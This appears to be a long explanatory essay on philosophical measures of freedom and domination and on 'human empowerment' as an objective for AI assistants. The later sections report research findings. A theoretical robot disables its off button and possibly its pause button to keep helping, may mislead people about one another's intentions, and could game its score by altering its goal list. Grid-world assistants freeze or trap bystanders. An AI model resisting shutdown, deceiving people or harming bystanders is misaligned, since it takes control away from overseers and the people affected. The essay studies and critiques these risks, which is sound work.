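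Kramer (2010) takes a middle view in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*. People are free to do whatever they are able to do. They are *unfree* to do something if they would be able to do it but for what someone else does or is disposed to do. Anything else they can't do is a mere inability. Kramer can't run a mile in under three minutes, so he isn't free to, but nobody has made him unfree to. Similarly, the lock makes the person unfree to enter the library, while the snow only makes them unable to. Recording the two kinds of loss separately seems sensible, because anyone who thinks the source is irrelevant can add them together.

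### Subtracting other people's actions

We could try to isolate interference by calculating empowerment with and without other people's actions. Removing the neighbour's lock raises the score from 1.585 bits to 2, so the neighbour has reduced the person's empowerment by 0.415 bits. When the snowdrift is the obstacle, there is no lock to remove, so the difference is zero.

Measuring interference requires a baseline, and "without other people's actions" is a poor one if we take it literally. Suppose someone locks a person in a building. Without the builders there would be no doors, so other people would appear to have given the person all the control they have. To measure the interference, we have to keep the building and remove only the lock, which means we have already decided which actions count as interference.

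Omissions raise the same difficulty. Suppose the neighbour could easily clear the snow but doesn't bother. The loss is zero compared with a neighbour who does nothing, but 0.415 bits compared with one who helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers deny that omissions ever make anyone unfree, while others count those for which someone is responsible. Philosophers disagree about actions in a similar way. On the *causal view*, any action that makes something impossible for someone else restricts their freedom, while the *moral responsibility view* also requires that we can hold the agent responsible for the obstacle. The causal view is easier to build into a measure, because people with different moral views could agree on the result.

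Even with an agreed baseline, subtraction can miss interference. If two neighbours each put a lock on the library door, removing just one lock leaves the door shut, so each neighbour appears to have done no harm. Carter avoids this with a test from Kramer's earlier work, under which an action contributes to an obstacle if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the obstacle. Either lock is enough to keep the door shut, so both neighbours count as sources of the obstacle.

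The case is harder if the neighbour locks the library but a snowdrift also blocks the way. The person couldn't enter even without the lock, so by Kramer's definition they are merely unable to enter, and subtraction gives the same answer. But the neighbour has still tried to shut them out, and people who value freedom apart from ability would object to the attempt.

A new option can also offset a lost one in the total. If the neighbour locks the library but opens a new door to the garden, the person still has 2 bits. To detect the interference, we would have to record which options other people removed as well as the change in the total.

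### Steiner's ratio and the problem of counting

The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a measure of negative freedom that includes prevention directly:

$$\frac{F}{F+U}$$

Here $F$ is the number of actions a person is free to perform and $U$ is the number that other people prevent. If we count each door as one action and leave out actions the person is merely unable to perform, the person scores 3/4 when a neighbour locks the library and 3/3 when snow blocks it, so the ratio distinguishes the two cases. But it also gives a perfect score to someone whom snow has left with only one door, so it is a poor measure of how much that person can do.

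Kramer argues that any fraction of this kind must leave out mere inabilities, because there are infinitely many of them. For example, nobody can fly around the galaxy once, twice, or any other number of times. Counting these inabilities as freedoms would make both the numerator and the denominator infinite, and counting them as unfreedoms would make the denominator infinite.

The actions people can perform are also hard to count. A driver who puts an arm out of the window to signal a turn has moved an arm, extended it through a window and signalled. If each description is a separate action, the list may never end. According to Cote, Ian Carter dealt with this in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) by adopting Donald Davidson's theory that these are three descriptions of one bodily movement.

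Carter weights each movement by how much space and time its foreseeable consequences occupy, because someone who can start an avalanche by clapping seems to have more freedom than someone whose clapping only makes a noise. He divides space and time into small cells to keep the number of movements finite. He also avoids counting the same consequences twice, so being able to fire the same shot with either hand adds little to being able to fire it with one.

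Like empowerment, Carter's measure increases little when an agent gains another way to produce the same result, and it depends on how finely we describe the world. But empowerment doesn't depend on the size of the results. A button that starts an avalanche and a button that turns on a lamp each provide 1 bit of empowerment, while Carter's measure gives the avalanche far more weight.

Carter measures options by their physical size rather than their importance. This seems strange, since a signature on a marriage certificate takes up less space than a sandcastle but usually matters more. He excludes importance because he thinks freedom is valuable even when we can't say which particular options are valuable, partly because we don't know what we will want later. Weighting options by their value would require us to know already which ones are valuable.

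Cote objects that the method is very hard to apply. Measuring someone's freedom of speech would mean estimating the movements and consequences involved in everything they could say. Carter suggests using the market value of people's resources and skills as a rough substitute, but this indicates only their overall freedom, not how free they are to speak.

### What a threat takes away

Many restrictions on freedom work by punishing actions rather than preventing them. On the *pure negative* view that Steiner and Carter hold, an action remains available to someone threatened with punishment for it. Carter says he would be unfree to enter a neighbour's garden if it were behind a three-metre wall he couldn't climb, but free to enter if the wall were two metres high and he could climb it with a huge effort. He would also be free to walk in through an open door, even if the neighbour credibly threatened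 to kill him for it.

Carter compares threats with offers. Offering a driver $10,000 not to park in a space will usually be more effective than threatening a $10 fine. If the threat removes the driver's freedom to park there, it is hard to see why the more effective offer doesn't. But few people who think of freedom as the absence of obstacles would say that an offer makes anyone less free.

Suppose a bandit demands someone's money or their life. The threat removes a *combination* of actions, since the victim can keep the money, or hand it over and walk away, but can't keep it and walk away. Carter measures overall freedom by counting such combinations. Someone who can do any one of three actions but can't combine them has three options, while someone who can also combine them has seven: three single actions, three pairs and one set of three. Carter discounts each combination by the probability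 that other people would prevent it if the person attempted it. If the bandit would carry out the threat 80% of the time, the victim has a 20% chance of being able to keep the money and walk away.

Empowerment can represent this if the horizon is long enough. Suppose each of the four doors leads to a room with four more doors, and all 16 end points are different. Two-step empowerment is then $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. If someone confines anyone who takes the fourth door, there are only 13 end points, 12 through the first three doors and one in confinement.

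| Consequence of choosing the fourth door | One-step empowerment (bits) | Two-step empowerment (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four more doors | 2 | 4 |
| Confinement half the time, otherwise four more doors | 2 | 3.81 |
| Certain confinement | 2 | 3.70 |
| None, because the door is blocked | 1.585 | 3.585 |

As with the arrests in the bus example, the punishment doesn't change one-step empowerment, because confinement is as easy to recognise as any room. Two-step empowerment falls because a confined person can't make a second choice. It falls less if the punishment is uncertain, and most if the door is blocked. Carter ranks them the same way, holding that actual violence reduces freedom more than the threat of it. Over longer horizons, lasting confinement reduces empowerment almost as much as a blocked door, since being able to enter a cell adds very little if the person can never leave it.

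But the two-step score would also be 3.70 bits if the fourth door led to a natural pit, so we would still need a separate record of who or what caused the loss.

In Carter's account, a threat reduces someone's freedom only if the other person really would carry it out. A bluff therefore doesn't reduce freedom, even if it works, but a secret plan to punish someone does. If the threat is a bluff, the person in the table still has 4 bits of two-step empowerment, although someone who believed the threat would calculate 3.70. Carter accepts that victims of a bluff are free to act otherwise, but says they still act *unfreely* because fear determines their choice. He adds that governments can't keep control for long by bluffing.

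Threats against other people are a more serious problem. If a government threatens to punish a dissident's brother, the dissident may give in even though nearly all of the dissident's own combinations of actions remain available. Carter replies that such penalties are rare in legal systems, partly because they cause resentment. This reply doesn't help measure freedom under governments that do use them.

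### The keeper who never locks the doors

Suppose a keeper has a key to every door in the four-door room and may lock the doors at any time, for any reason, but is kind and never does. The person in the room has 2 bits of empowerment, the same as if there were no keeper.

Republican philosophers think this person is unfree. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where a slave was the standard example of an unfree person, however much the master allowed. One person dominates another's choice if they can interfere in it more or less at will. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics may let the worker say anything at election time, but the worker speaks with the employer's permission.

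People can be dominated without noticing it. Pettit says that those who learn only later that someone had this power over them were still dominated at the time. But the dominating party must know about their power, so a keeper who had the key in a drawer without realising it would not dominate anyone.

Carter and Kramer think that probabilities can account for most of what is wrong with domination. If the keeper locks all the doors a tenth of the time, without warning, the person's choice determines the result only in the other nine-tenths, and empowerment is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ bits. Even a kind keeper may lock the doors on a bad day, or die and leave the keys to someone cruel. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, argue that a slave could be nearly as free as anyone else only if the master were extremely unlikely ever to interfere, to sell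 the slave or to die without arranging the slave's release, which they consider wildly unrealistic.

Dominated people may also avoid interference only by pleasing those with power over them, which rules out some combinations of actions. Suppose the keeper leaves the four doors open as long as the person is polite. If the person could be polite or rude and then choose any door, there would be eight distinguishable results, or 3 bits. With this keeper, politeness allows four results and rudeness only one, so the person has $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. A month of records might include no locked doors, because the person was polite every day.

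The probabilities of interference must therefore be conditional on what the person tries to do. Cote reads Carter's 1999 measure as using the overall probability, which would be low for anyone too frightened to disobey. Carter's 2007 paper explicitly uses the probability given an attempt. Empowerment does the same, provided the model of the keeper correctly predicts how the keeper would respond to actions the person never takes.

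For republicans, making interference unlikely isn't enough if it remains possible. We can represent this by calculating empowerment for the worst thing the keeper could do:

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{worst}}(s) = \min_{\pi_k \in K}\; \mathfrak{E}(s;\pi_k)$$

where $K$ is the set of policies the keeper has the power to follow. In the table below, pushing on a locked door counts as an action and leaves the person in the first room.

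| The keeper's power | What the keeper does | Empowerment (bits) | Worst case (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can't lock any doors | Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Can lock every door | Never locks them | 2 | 0 |
| Can lock every door | Locks them all a tenth of the time | 1.8 | 0 |
| Can lock the library and the workshop | Never locks them | 2 | 1.585 |
| Can lock the library and the workshop | Always locks both | 1.585 | 1.585 |

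The third column depends on how the keeper is likely to behave, as Carter and Kramer recommend. The last column depends only on how much power the keeper has, which is closer to Pettit's view. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, notes that the two approaches might agree about who is free either because they describe the same thing or because they describe different things that usually occur together. The table supports the second explanation, since replacing a careless keeper with a kind one changes the third column but not the last.

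Even the worst case doesn't quite measure what republicans mean by freedom, because they don't object to interference that suitable institutions force to serve the interests of those affected. If a fire regulation that the residents control requires the keeper to lock the workshop at night, both scores may fall, but a republican could say that nobody has lost any freedom.

### Is everyone unfree in the worst case?

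The worst case depends on which of other people's policies we include. If we include everything they could physically do, everyone scores zero. Carter and Shnayderman imagine Mark, an ordinary man whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, Mark is as unfree as a slave with a kind master or someone who is about to be stabbed.

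Their main target is a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, who keep the republican concern with possible interference but count lawful interference too. Pettit's own theory has a partial answer. Mark's wife couldn't stab him with impunity, whereas the law lets a master do almost anything to a slave. But this makes freedom depend on how reliable punishment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether a street would be free of domination if 70% of stabbings led to prosecution, or even if all did and some people were still stabbed.

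Groups cause further trouble because coalitions, which Braham used to explain what people are free to do, can also dominate. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that citizens powerful enough to resist their government must also be powerful enough to dominate any individual among them. Republicans have replied that a group dominates someone only if its members are aware of each other's intentions and have an obvious way to act together. This condition excludes two strangers who might have mugged someone if they had met, but it doesn't clearly exclude a large majority that could easily organise.

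Pettit now asks only for *adequate* security, and only in the choices that matter most in a given society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. People have enough security when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Social norms may provide some of this security, so the law needn't prevent every possible abuse. In the formula, $K$ would exclude whatever the law and social pressure reliably deter. Mark would then score 2 bits in the four-door room, and the slave would still score zero.

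A critic can reply that "reliably" just means "probably". This is largely right, but the two sides may be using different probabilities. A kind master is unlikely to interfere because of goodwill, while a hostile neighbour may be unlikely to interfere because of the police. We could therefore measure how much control the person would keep if the other party *wanted* to interfere. If the law would stop a hostile neighbour from locking the doors 95% of the time, the person would keep $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$ bits. If nothing would stop a hostile master, the slave would keep none. This measure allows for degrees of domination, so it doesn't make everyone equally unfree, but someone must still decide how determined the hostile person is, because no law deters everybody.

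Cote adapts the measure applied to Willy and Regina, but scores each option from 0 to 1 by how much the world would have to change for that option to disappear. A master only has to change his mind to lock a door, so a slave's options score close to zero even if the master is very unlikely to do so. A citizen's right to protest scores higher if removing it would require a change in the constitution.

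Cote applies this to an example from Sen about Alice, who has a disability and needs help with many tasks. At first she has no helpers, then volunteers assist her, and finally she can afford to hire people and replace anyone who leaves. Cote's measure registers both that Alice can do more once she has volunteers and that she stops depending on other people's goodwill once she can hire help. A measure of only one of these would miss the other improvement.

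This approach also has problems. Two people who each have only one option can receive different scores if one option is more secure, although neither has any choice. There may also be a very similar world in which someone kills Alice, which would make all her options equally insecure. Cote suggests measuring how many nearby possibilities leave an option open, instead of the distance to the nearest one that removes it. Both versions require a way to measure how far apart possible worlds are, and people may disagree about that as much as they disagree about freedom.

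## What happens when an AI system is told to increase human power?

A measure can describe the world fairly well and still be a bad target, because a system that maximises it may exploit the cases where the measure is wrong. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of the useless switches, a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would switch on the board and leave the doors not working.

The idea is attractive because giving someone more options should help with most goals, so an assistant wouldn't need to guess what the person wants and risk helping with the wrong thing. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani discussed empowerment as a guide for robots in 2017, mainly for one robot with one person. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues built an assistant on this principle. Heitzig and Potham report that Du's team replaced channel capacity with the variety of end points that a simulated person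 reached by acting at random. Most of the early tests took place in grid worlds and simple video games.

### Writing the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applied the idea to coding assistants. Such assistants often suggest a long block of code that starts well and then solves the wrong problem, so the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. The researchers wanted an assistant that would stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

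Their method takes a finished program and cuts it at a random point. A language model $\hat\pi$ then estimates how likely the next $i$ tokens (words or fragments of words) were, given the text so far. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch for which

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta$$

With $\eta = 0.32$, the stretch must have had a probability of at least 80%. With $\eta = 4$, about 6% is enough.

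Since a person's effective empowerment can't exceed the uncertainty about their next action, the programmer gives up very little influence by letting the assistant write a line they were almost certain to write. But the method never calculates how much influence the programmer has afterwards, and a predictable action may still matter. In the four-door room, such an assistant would open the library door for the person who goes there every day, and the kitchen door for the smoker who has resolved to stay out.

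The researchers first tested the method with a language model, Gemma 3, in the role of the programmer. On 554 competitive programming problems, Gemma's success rate was on average 192% higher with the new assistants than with a conventionally trained one. Gemma had also written the programs used to train the assistants, which may have made it unusually easy to predict, but the method still beat the baselines when a Llama model played the programmer.

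Eighteen people then each worked on a Python problem with two assistants, without knowing which was which. The comparison assistant was an untrained version of the same model, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Most participants (78%) said they would rather use the new assistant. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other, and its suggestions were roughly half as long.

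This is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner. It is weaker evidence for empowerment as a target, since someone could have arrived at the same rule without that concept by telling the assistant to stop when unsure.

### The person next to the user

Helping one person can reduce someone else's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't meet.

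They studied this on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to a goal square, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it, while an assistant moves the boxes. Some assistants learned to increase the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, out of 100 per row.

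| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. In the layouts that Yang and colleagues examined closely, an assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant had less reason to stop them because its calculation of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander moved at random. If so, the 27% reflects a convenient modelling assumption rather than regard for the bystander.

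Some harms were less direct. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner by a box because the user's goal never appeared there. As with the neighbour who doesn't clear the snow, whether this inaction counts as disempowering depends on the baseline. It does here, because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

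The definition also counts any loss, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect would lower the bystander's score in about half of all layouts, so the 96% is much more convincing than the figures near 50%.

Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's, with equal weights. They tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that empowered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. A plain sum also allows a large enough gain for one person to offset another person's total loss.

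### Adding up power across people and time

Heitzig and Potham aim to prevent that trade. They add up individual power, $I_h$, across people as follows:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as their power grows, and $\xi$ sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. This form follows from axioms much like those for individual power. One requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, and another that adding an all-powerful person leaves it unchanged. For two people and $\xi = 1$:

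| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Plain sum | Aggregate power $P$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | Unlimited | 0 |

The last two rows show the protection that Heitzig and Potham want. If two people have one bit each, no gain for the first can make up for taking away the second person's last choice between two options.

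This protection weakens quickly as the number of people grows. When $\xi = 1$ and three people have one bit each, raising two of them above two bits outweighs reducing the third to zero. In general, a person's last bit is safe from gains to $k$ others only if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. Protecting it from gains to a million others requires a $\xi$ of about 20, and the total then depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power. Heitzig and Potham used $\xi = 1$ in their 2025 simulation.

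They then combine the totals over time and over possible futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ discounts the future, $\eta$ penalises uneven power over time, and $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. The axioms also allow formulas that are indifferent to unevenness or favour it, but Heitzig and Potham choose formulas that penalise it because of the incentives they give the robot. The robot is more likely to pick actions with higher $L$, but doesn't always pick the highest, as a precaution against errors in the measure.

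Both sums consist of penalties, so each additional person or moment lowers the score. If two people have two bits each, adding a third person with three bits lowers $P$ from 1 to 0.68. A longer future also scores lower than a shorter one with the same power at every moment. A robot that maximized this score could have a reason to prevent births or cut the future short. The model avoids the first problem by fixing the set of people in advance, and a modeller could avoid the second by making all futures equally long. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics questions are likely to arise in very large settings.

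### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about simple situations with one robot and one person.

In one of these, the robot decides how many options to offer. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, the best number is about

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

where $\beta$ is how rational the person is and $\zeta$ is the exponent that favours reliable goals. With $\zeta = 2$, the robot would offer about 19 options when $\beta = 3$ and about six when $\beta = 2$. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could.

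Heitzig and Potham describe this as not overwhelming people, which is sensible for a menu of 10,000 items but looks worse in the four-door room. For the person with $\beta = 1$, bolting two doors raises the chance of picking the right door to a remaining room from 48% to 73%, and raises individual power from −0.15 to 0.10 bits. The robot would therefore prefer to bolt them, and anyone who wanted a room behind a bolted door could reasonably object.

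Suppose the person gives the robot the wrong command one time in ten, and outcomes are discounted by 1% for each step of delay. Asking for confirmation once raises the discounted chance of the intended outcome from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, because the person has more chances to make a mistake, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

The robot also has a reason to make binding commitments. If the person is perfectly rational but thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out, the robot does at least as well by committing in advance to how it will respond. For example, a robot that controlled the four doors would gain by labelling them correctly and leaving the labels alone.

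A less comforting result is that, for most settings of the model, the robot disables an off button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. It leaves a pause button working unless the person is too likely to use the buttons or the robot's help is worth too much. But the robot uses its own model to estimate what its help is worth, so if it overestimates that value, it could disable the pause button too.

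The simulation from 2025 is much simpler. A person stood behind a locked door in a small grid, and the robot didn't know where they wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, so the objective can produce useful help that takes several steps. The simulation doesn't test the formula for combining different people's power, since it included only one person, and ordinary empowerment would probably also have rewarded opening the door.

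Heitzig and Potham's other predictions are conjectures. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, and to divide resources equally unless power rises very steeply with resources. They also think a robot that did research might make discoveries only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. The robot might also mislead people about one another's intentions when false beliefs would help them coordinate. To discourage this, they suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts.

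### Harm, power over others and convenient goals

A robot that helps people achieve their goals will sometimes help with cruel ones. Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot would also take victims into account, so it would tend not to give anyone the means to harm others.

The robot's reluctance depends on $\xi$. Suppose two people have one bit of power each, and a weapon would give the first person a second bit, but using it would reduce the other person to zero. With $\eta = \rho = 1$, the robot hands over the weapon whenever the chance of its use is below $2^{-\xi}$. This threshold is one half for $\xi = 1$ and about one in a million for $\xi = 20$. The reply therefore works only with a very strong aversion to inequality. It also covers only harms that reduce someone's power, and a person can suffer pain or humiliation without losing any options.

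Power over others is a harder case. The kind keeper who never locks the doors leaves everyone's individual power unchanged. If the key lets the keeper attain more goals, the robot even has a reason to hand it over. Heitzig and Potham say they haven't studied people's ability to influence one another's power. Their remedy for dependence on the robot itself is to make the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even minimising human power. The best reply to the objection is probably to have the robot assume the same about people. A robot that allowed for the keeper turning hostile would count the key as a threat, much as republicans do.

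A robot could also raise its score by changing what counts as a goal. The most promising defence is to keep the list of goals and the model of human behaviour out of the robot's control, and to add the independent testing that Heitzig and Potham call for. This defence is incomplete if the robot's actions affect the data its developers later use to update the model. Having the robot sometimes choose a lower-scoring action limits how far it exploits a mistake in the list of goals, but does not correct the mistake.

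### Starting from what people value

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, take the opposite approach and base their model of assistance on Sen's and Nussbaum's capabilities. They distinguish two groups of possible lives within a person's capability set. A person's *real freedom* is the set of lives that meet a minimum standard for every basic capability, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list. Their *maximal life plans* are those that no available alternative beats, judged by their own considered values.

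An AI system may affect someone only if it leaves them at least one life that meets the minimum standards and any maximal life plan it removes has a replacement that is at least as good by their own values. The system gives real assistance if it improves either the group of lives that meet the minimum standards or the group of maximal life plans. A voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone gives most people only a weak benefit, and a board of useless switches would do no better.

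These conditions protect anyone the system affects, so a bystander whose options are restricted has grounds for complaint even though the assistant works for someone else. The model also distinguishes considered values from passing desires, which no measure in bits does. London and Heidari give the example of someone who installs software to stop themselves from sending messages while drunk. The software reduces their options for the evening but serves what they want on reflection.

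The list of capabilities is essential. If a slave has come to want only the kitchen, bolting the other doors removes no life plan the slave values, so it satisfies the second condition. A minimum standard for control over one's surroundings can still rule it out. But the first condition is weak, as London and Heidari acknowledge, because one acceptable life is enough to satisfy it.

Heitzig and Potham object that a system would need a deep understanding of what things mean to people, and that the list is hard to compile. London and Heidari offer their criteria as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and don't intend anyone to automate them. Designers could combine the two approaches by using the criteria to reject actions that a power-maximising robot proposes.

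### Measuring gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose power without any sudden takeover. As AI systems outcompeted people in the economy and culture, people would lose the roles through which they now keep both in line with human values. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out how societies absorb new technology. Better measurements would help settle this disagreement.

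How much people use AI is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Someone who has an AI system write all their code may have far more control over what their software does, or may no longer be able to tell what it does. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to distinguish AI use that helpfully augments people from AI use that displaces human influence.

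In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make the objection using navigation as an example. Someone who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without losing power. On their account, an interaction disempowers a person when it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values.

A language model rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming that the user was the target of a conspiracy. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. This supports the objection,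 since the most common use was among the least worrying.

Actual harm is harder to detect. Signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that the assistant drafted and later wrote that the words weren't really theirs. These figures are probably too low, because the conversations don't show harm that users never notice or never return to mention. User ratings don't help detect it either, since users rated the worrying conversations more favorably than average. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share of worrying ones rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who left ratings may also have changed.

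Single conversations can't show whether someone's power is shrinking over the years. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a formal index of the power a person loses as they come to rely on an adviser, but the work is purely theoretical. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions losing 8% of their capacity a year. That rate comes from studies of outsourcing and of skills lost through reliance on AI, so the result is a projection rather than a measurement of lost power.

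Testing what happens when people disagree with the system would give more direct evidence. A hospital or ministry could have staff overrule the AI on a random sample of low-risk decisions, then record whether they could work out an alternative and whether the outcome followed their choice. If the answer to both remained yes year after year, heavy use of the AI would be little cause for concern.
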